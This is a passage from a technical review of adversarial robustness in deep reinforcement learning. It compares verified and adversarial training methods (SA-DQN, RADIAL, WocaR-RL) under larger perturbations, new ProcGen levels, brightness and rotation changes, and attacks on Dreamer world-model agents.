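Liang and colleagues give training times of 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for WocaR-DQN. The first two match the earlier paper's figures exactly, so they may not be independent measurements.

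### Experience for a learned adversary

Training an adversary takes extra experience, which WocaR-RL does not need. Liang and colleagues list about 2 million steps for WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and 5 million for ATLA, which trains an adversary.

The WocaR-RL paper reports that, on Walker2d, WocaR-RL used about half the training steps and half the time of PA-ATLA, and its return under the strongest attack was about 20% higher. On Ant, it used 25% fewer steps and 32% less time. These figures compare the methods at their chosen settings, so they don't show how few training steps PA-ATLA could have used to reach the same return.

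Choosing settings and testing the trained agent also take computation. Zhang and colleagues tried six penalty weights for SA-PPO, each requiring at least one full training run. Testing can take far more computation than training. Andam and colleagues' evaluation, for example, took about 1,380 CPU-hours per agent and robot.

### Larger networks

The computation needed for interval bounds should grow at about the same rate as the computation needed to run the network. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on ProcGen with IMPALA-CNN, a much larger network than the ones they used for Atari. Training for 25 million steps took about 8 hours with RADIAL and 4 hours without it, which is about the factor of two that interval bounds would suggest.

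Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have used the same tighter relaxation to train very large image classifiers on a reduced version of ImageNet. Computing time alone therefore need not rule out larger agents. But looser bounds in deeper networks could still cause a greater loss of natural return.

The ProcGen agents lost return. On the levels used for training, the average score fell from 30.2 to 28.0 in FruitBot (7%), from 8.3 to 7.1 in CoinRun (14%) and from 8.7 to 6.6 in Jumper (24%). The drop may be due to the weighting of the loss rather than the network's size. Oikarinen and colleagues used κ = 0.5 on ProcGen, without trying other values, and κ = 0.8 for their Atari DQNs. Relative to the ordinary loss, the robustness term therefore had four times as much weight on ProcGen as in the Atari DQNs.

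In Jumper, RADIAL's gain in robustness hardly justified its loss of ordinary return at 1/255, the perturbation budget it was trained for. Under PGD attacks at that budget, ordinary PPO scored 6.61 and RADIAL 6.70, a difference smaller than the sampling error. Taken at face value, the scores mean that RADIAL has the higher average return only if an attacker disturbs more than about 96% of episodes. At 5/255, where ordinary PPO fell to 3.42 and RADIAL scored 6.83, that threshold drops to 38%.

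More recent work has not settled how the loss in ordinary return changes with network size. Andam and colleagues' 2026 evaluation used the same small network for every agent. A direct test would train small and large networks on the same game, with the penalty tuned separately for each.

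## Changes the training did not cover

Verified and adversarial training both prepare an agent for a chosen set of perturbations, usually an ℓ∞ ball of fixed size around each observation. After deployment, the agent may also encounter larger perturbations, unfamiliar surroundings, or brighter or slightly tilted images. Certificates for that set don't cover these changes, so the agent's performance under them can only be measured by experiment.

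### Larger perturbations

Oikarinen and colleagues attacked agents trained at 1/255 with 10 steps of PGD at up to five times that budget.

| Game and agent | No attack | 3/255 | 5/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
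| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

On Pong, SA-DQN won every point at 3/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255. Its certificates at 1/255 did not predict this drop. They covered every step tested, while RADIAL-DQN, which had a lower certification rate, still won every point at 5/255. The ordinary A3C agent, which had no robust training, did about as well as SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that its max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, make it less sensitive to small changes.

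Pong is the extreme case. On BankHeist, SA-DQN kept 91% of its natural return at 5/255, and on Freeway it kept 92%.

The safety margins in the two losses may explain part of the difference. RADIAL's margin is half the difference between two actions' Q-values. If the intervals widen in proportion to the budget, an agent that meets this margin at 1/255 is also certifiable at 2/255. SA-DQN's margin is a fixed number, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1. An action that leads by 10 on the true observation can therefore satisfy the loss with a guaranteed lead of only 1 at 1/255. Under the same assumption about the intervals, that guarantee disappears at about 1.1/255. Neither margin extends to 5/255, so RADIAL's loss did not ensure its result there.

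For the simulated robots, Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the budget from the 0.075 used in training to 0.15 and attacked the agents with MAD. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO kept 74% of its natural return, SA-PPO 97% and ordinary PPO 18%. On Hopper, they kept 67%, 63% and 35% respectively. The SA-PPO figures are probably too favourable, since MAD is a weak test of that method. Andam and colleagues' SA agent for Walker2d lost most of its return under the Robust Sarsa attack when the budget doubled.

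### New game levels

ProcGen generates random levels, so a developer can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Oikarinen and colleagues trained each agent on 200 levels at a budget of 1/255, then ran 1,000 episodes on levels drawn from the full range.

| Game and agent | Training levels, no attack | New levels, no attack | New levels, 1/255 | New levels, 5/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
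| FruitBot, PPO | 30.20 | 26.09 | 22.53 | 8.51 |
| FruitBot, RADIAL-PPO | 28.03 | 26.08 | 26.06 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun, PPO | 8.31 | 6.65 | 5.22 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun, RADIAL-PPO | 7.12 | 6.66 | 6.71 | 6.67 |
| Jumper, PPO | 8.69 | 4.22 | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| Jumper, RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 3.85 | 3.93 | 3.59 |

RADIAL's robustness carried over to new levels in FruitBot and CoinRun, even under perturbations five times as large as those used in training. In Jumper, both agents did badly on new levels, and RADIAL's advantage at a perturbation size of 5/255 was only about two standard errors.

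Without an attack, RADIAL scored lower than ordinary PPO on the training levels of FruitBot and CoinRun, but the two agents scored the same on new levels. One possible reason is that PPO partly memorised the 200 training levels from small visual details, and RADIAL's loss function made such details harder to use. If so, the drop in return on training levels overstates what a developer would lose in deployment. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their standard errors cover variation between episodes but not between training runs.

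These experiments changed the level and the size of the perturbation, but the perturbations were still small independent changes to each pixel.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested different kinds of changes, including brighter or dimmer frames, median blur (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood), compression artifacts, and small rotations, shifts and changes of perspective. Producing these changes requires no access to the agent's network. The paper compares SA-DQN, RADIAL and an ordinary Double DQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimation of Q-values.

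The measure, called "impact", is the drop in score divided by the difference between the normal score and the lowest possible score. An impact of 0 means the score did not drop, and 1 means it fell to the lowest possible.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
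| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Almost every agent collapsed under almost every change. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees or a shift of one pixel in each direction was enough to cause a collapse. The one clear exception was the robustly trained SA-DQN agent in BankHeist, which was barely affected by blur.

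Korkmaz nevertheless concludes that ordinary agents are more robust than agents trained with these methods. The table can't support that conclusion. It uses settings that had already ruined the ordinary agents' performance in an earlier experiment, so a robust agent could hardly do worse.

The conclusion relies instead on a second experiment, which varied the strength of four of the changes. In the clearest example, brightness shifts from 3.1 to 20 made the robustly trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary agent. The description does not specify which game or robust training method was used.

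The brightness result is also hard to reconcile with the PGD tests. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an attacker with a budget of 3/255 could shift the brightness by 3. Yet under PGD at that budget, SA-DQN won every point on Pong and scored 1,213 on BankHeist. PGD may have missed a simple harmful change, or the agents in the two studies may have differed. Korkmaz averages over 10 independent runs but doesn't say whether these are separately trained agents or repeated games by one agent.

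Most of the changes were far larger than the budget used in training. In BankHeist, the brightness and contrast setting multiplied each pixel value by 1.2 and added 40, so a typical pixel moved by at least 40 times the permitted 1/255. Shifts and rotations can change a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white. Robust training could therefore have worked as intended despite the collapse.

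More broadly, Korkmaz argues that the ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of how visible a change is. Korkmaz instead used a distance based on the internal activations of an image network, which is meant to match human judgement. In Pong, an optimized attack had a distance of 0.61 from the original frames, blur 0.035 and the perspective change 0.014, yet all three were about equally damaging. The order was different in BankHeist, where blur had a larger distance than the attack. But the Pong results support the point that an agent can be safe within its ℓ∞ budget and still fail after a change that a person would hardly notice.

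### How robust training could increase sensitivity to brightness

A small example shows how the brightness result could arise. Suppose an agent's preferred action scores 5 higher than the next best action, and this lead depends on 100 pixels with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the lead by 100ε, so the action changes once ε exceeds 0.05. A uniform change in brightness doesn't affect the lead, because the weights cancel.

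Suppose robust training replaces all the weights with −0.1. The attacker can then lower the lead by only 10ε and needs a budget of 0.5, ten times as large as before. But brightening the whole picture by 0.5 now changes the action too. The ℓ∞ penalty doesn't discourage this, since it depends on the sum of the absolute weights (10 instead of 100), not on whether they cancel. The agent is still provably safe against brightness shifts below 0.5.

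A brightness shift has a low spatial frequency because it varies little from pixel to pixel, while the alternating pattern has a high one. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) studied real agents, both SA-DQN and ordinary ones, by computing the smallest perturbation that changed the chosen action and measuring its frequencies. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for SA-DQN were more concentrated at low frequencies than those for ordinary agents. Resistance to blur in BankHeist fits this pattern, because blur mainly removes fine detail.

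Korkmaz describes these attacks as overcoming SA-DQN's certified defence, since the perturbations stayed below 1/255. But no attack can change an action that has a valid certificate, so the attacks must have succeeded in states without one, or on agents with lower certification rates than the agents Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Oikarinen and colleagues tested. Their bounds had certified every step on Freeway.

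A developer can include brightness changes in the training set. A verifier can then treat the brightness shift as the network's only uncertain input, rather than treating every pixel as uncertain. In the example, the resulting bound would depend on the sum of the weights, which is 0 for the ordinary agent and −10 for the robust one. A penalty on the bound would therefore favour weights that cancel out. Oikarinen and colleagues name contrast and brightness as the next step for RADIAL and cite existing verification methods for them.

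### Sensitivity that moves to other pixels

In the same 2021 study, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and checked which action the agent then preferred. Korkmaz then used the agent's value estimates for the unaltered image to calculate how much value the agent would lose by taking that action. The resulting map shows which pixels matter to the agent's choice.

Korkmaz measured how concentrated each map was by dividing its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries, by its ℓ2 norm. If n pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, this ratio would be √n, so its square roughly estimates how many of the 7,056 pixels are influential.

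| Game | Ordinary agent | SA-DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The ordinary and robustly trained agents were mostly sensitive to pixels in different places. In Freeway, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lay where the agent moves, while SA-DQN's formed a grid across the picture. Korkmaz suggests that robust training separates an agent's weaknesses from the features that matter to the game. RoadRunner doesn't fit this idea well, because there the ordinary agent, not the robust one, was sensitive to an area it could never enter. In BankHeist, the pattern of sensitive pixels around the fuel gauge stayed the same.

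The maps show that SA-DQN has weaknesses of its own, but they don't show that it has more. Shrinking every entry in a map by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so an agent with a few mild weaknesses could have the same ratio as one with a few severe ones.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) repeated the comparison with a different method. It computes the direction in which a small change to each frame would most quickly undermine the chosen action, then finds the direction the frames have most in common. SA-DQN's shared direction was again concentrated on a few areas, away from those of the ordinary agent. However, its frequencies were spread more evenly, whereas the earlier comparison found a shift to low frequencies.

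SA-DQN's sensitivity also varied more over time in RoadRunner and Freeway, with sharp peaks in some frames. An attacker who can alter only a few frames could exploit these peaks. However, the plotted values are standardised, apparently against each agent's own typical level, so an agent that is very stable in most frames can have high peaks even if it is less sensitive than the ordinary agent in absolute terms. The study doesn't compare the agents' returns, so it can't show which is safer.

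### Distorted values for the other actions

SA-DQN's penalty pushes the network to rate the best action above the others by a fixed margin, even if the actions are really worth almost the same. Suppose two actions are worth 5.00 and 4.95, and the margin is 1. The true gap is 0.05, so the network can reach the margin only by adding 0.95 of error to its estimates. Ordinary Q-learning corrects an estimate when the agent takes that action, so errors in rarely chosen actions add less to the training loss. If the agent takes the second action a twentieth as often as the first, the network reaches the margin with the least Q-learning loss by lowering the second estimate by about 0.905 and raising the first by about 0.045.

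Even the small increase can build up, because the training target for each state includes the highest estimate in the next state. If every state adds 0.045 and γ = 0.99, the total overestimate can reach 0.045/(1 − 0.99) = 4.5. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN's estimates with the discounted rewards that followed in one episode of Freeway, and found that the estimates were consistently too high. RADIAL's estimates were closer to the rewards, as expected from its smaller margin for nearly equal actions.

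The penalty can also change which action ranks second. Suppose two joystick moves do the same thing and are worth 5, while a third is worth 4.7. SA-DQN has to separate the identical moves, so it lowers the value it assigns to one of them until it equals the third's, and either could then rank second.

In the 2021 workshop paper *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz tested the ranking of actions by making agents take their second-choice action in a growing share of states. SA-DQN's score fell further than the ordinary agent's. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent never lost more than 55% of its score, even when it took its second choice in a large share of states. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training estimates the values of non-optimal actions better, and suggests that robust training may cause overestimation. This experiment couldn't detect overestimation,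 because adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the ranking unchanged. The larger fall might also mean that the SA-DQN agent recovers less well from any mistake. The result is an average over 10 episodes.

An agent that always takes its top action doesn't use the ranking of the others, so these ranking errors are often harmless. They matter when an attack is strong enough to displace the top action, because the agent may then take a bad action instead. They also affect calculations that use the other Q-values, such as WocaR-DQN's state weights and the greedy worst-case reward.

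The mechanism shouldn't affect every kind of robust training. SA-PPO penalises changes in the policy's output, which is separate from the value estimates, and RS-DQN applies the stability requirement to a student network whose scores needn't equal returns. Korkmaz is the sole author of these four studies. In three of them, SA-DQN is the only robust method examined, and the fourth adds RADIAL on two games. None of the four includes WocaR-RL or training against a learned adversary in its comparisons.

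### Agents with a learned world model

The agents discussed so far mostly choose each action from the current observation. Dreamer agents instead compress each camera image into an internal state that also carries memory of earlier images. They learn a model of how this state changes and train their policy on sequences that the model generates. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of this type on 20 simulated tasks, half robotic manipulation and half other control tasks such as balancing and walking.

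Each attack had one of five objectives: changing the policy's output, making the policy more random, lowering the critic's value estimate, moving the internal state, or making that state differ from the model's prediction. Scores are averages over a range of perturbation budgets, and a score of 1 roughly means full performance. R2-Dreamer was the most robust of the four agents. Under random noise, it scored 0.87 on manipulation tasks and 0.82 on the others, but its average over the five attacks was only 0.56 on manipulation tasks and 0.38 on the others.

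Changing the policy's output as much as possible, as MAD does, was the most damaging objective in only 12 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the value estimate was the most damaging in 32, and increasing randomness in 28. The value attack's success is surprising because the critic, which produces that estimate, doesn't choose actions during a test. A likely reason is that the policy and the critic use the same internal state, so an image that distorts the output of one often distorts the output of the other.

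The timing of attacks also affected how much harm they did. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer's average score, which here includes the random-noise test, was 0.58 when attacks covered every frame, 0.75 when they covered only the first half of the episode, 0.81 when they covered only the second half, and 0.94 when they covered every fourth frame. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. Early attacks can also leave the robot in a bad physical position for the rest of the episode, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

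The benchmark compares only JPEG compression, median filtering and added noise, defences that alter the image before the agent sees it. Compression and filtering recovered part of the lost performance, but less when the attacker took them into account. They helped most in a task where the robot slides a plate and least in balancing a pole, where smoothing can hide the thin pole. Filtering also changes the image in ways the agent may not tolerate. In Korkmaz's tests, median blur alone made an ordinary Pong agent lose by 21 points.

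The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether verified or adversarial training would protect these agents. Verified training would also need broader bounds, because a Dreamer agent's action depends on a memory that earlier attacks may have altered. The bounds would have to cover every internal state those attacks could have produced, as well as every allowed version of the current observation.
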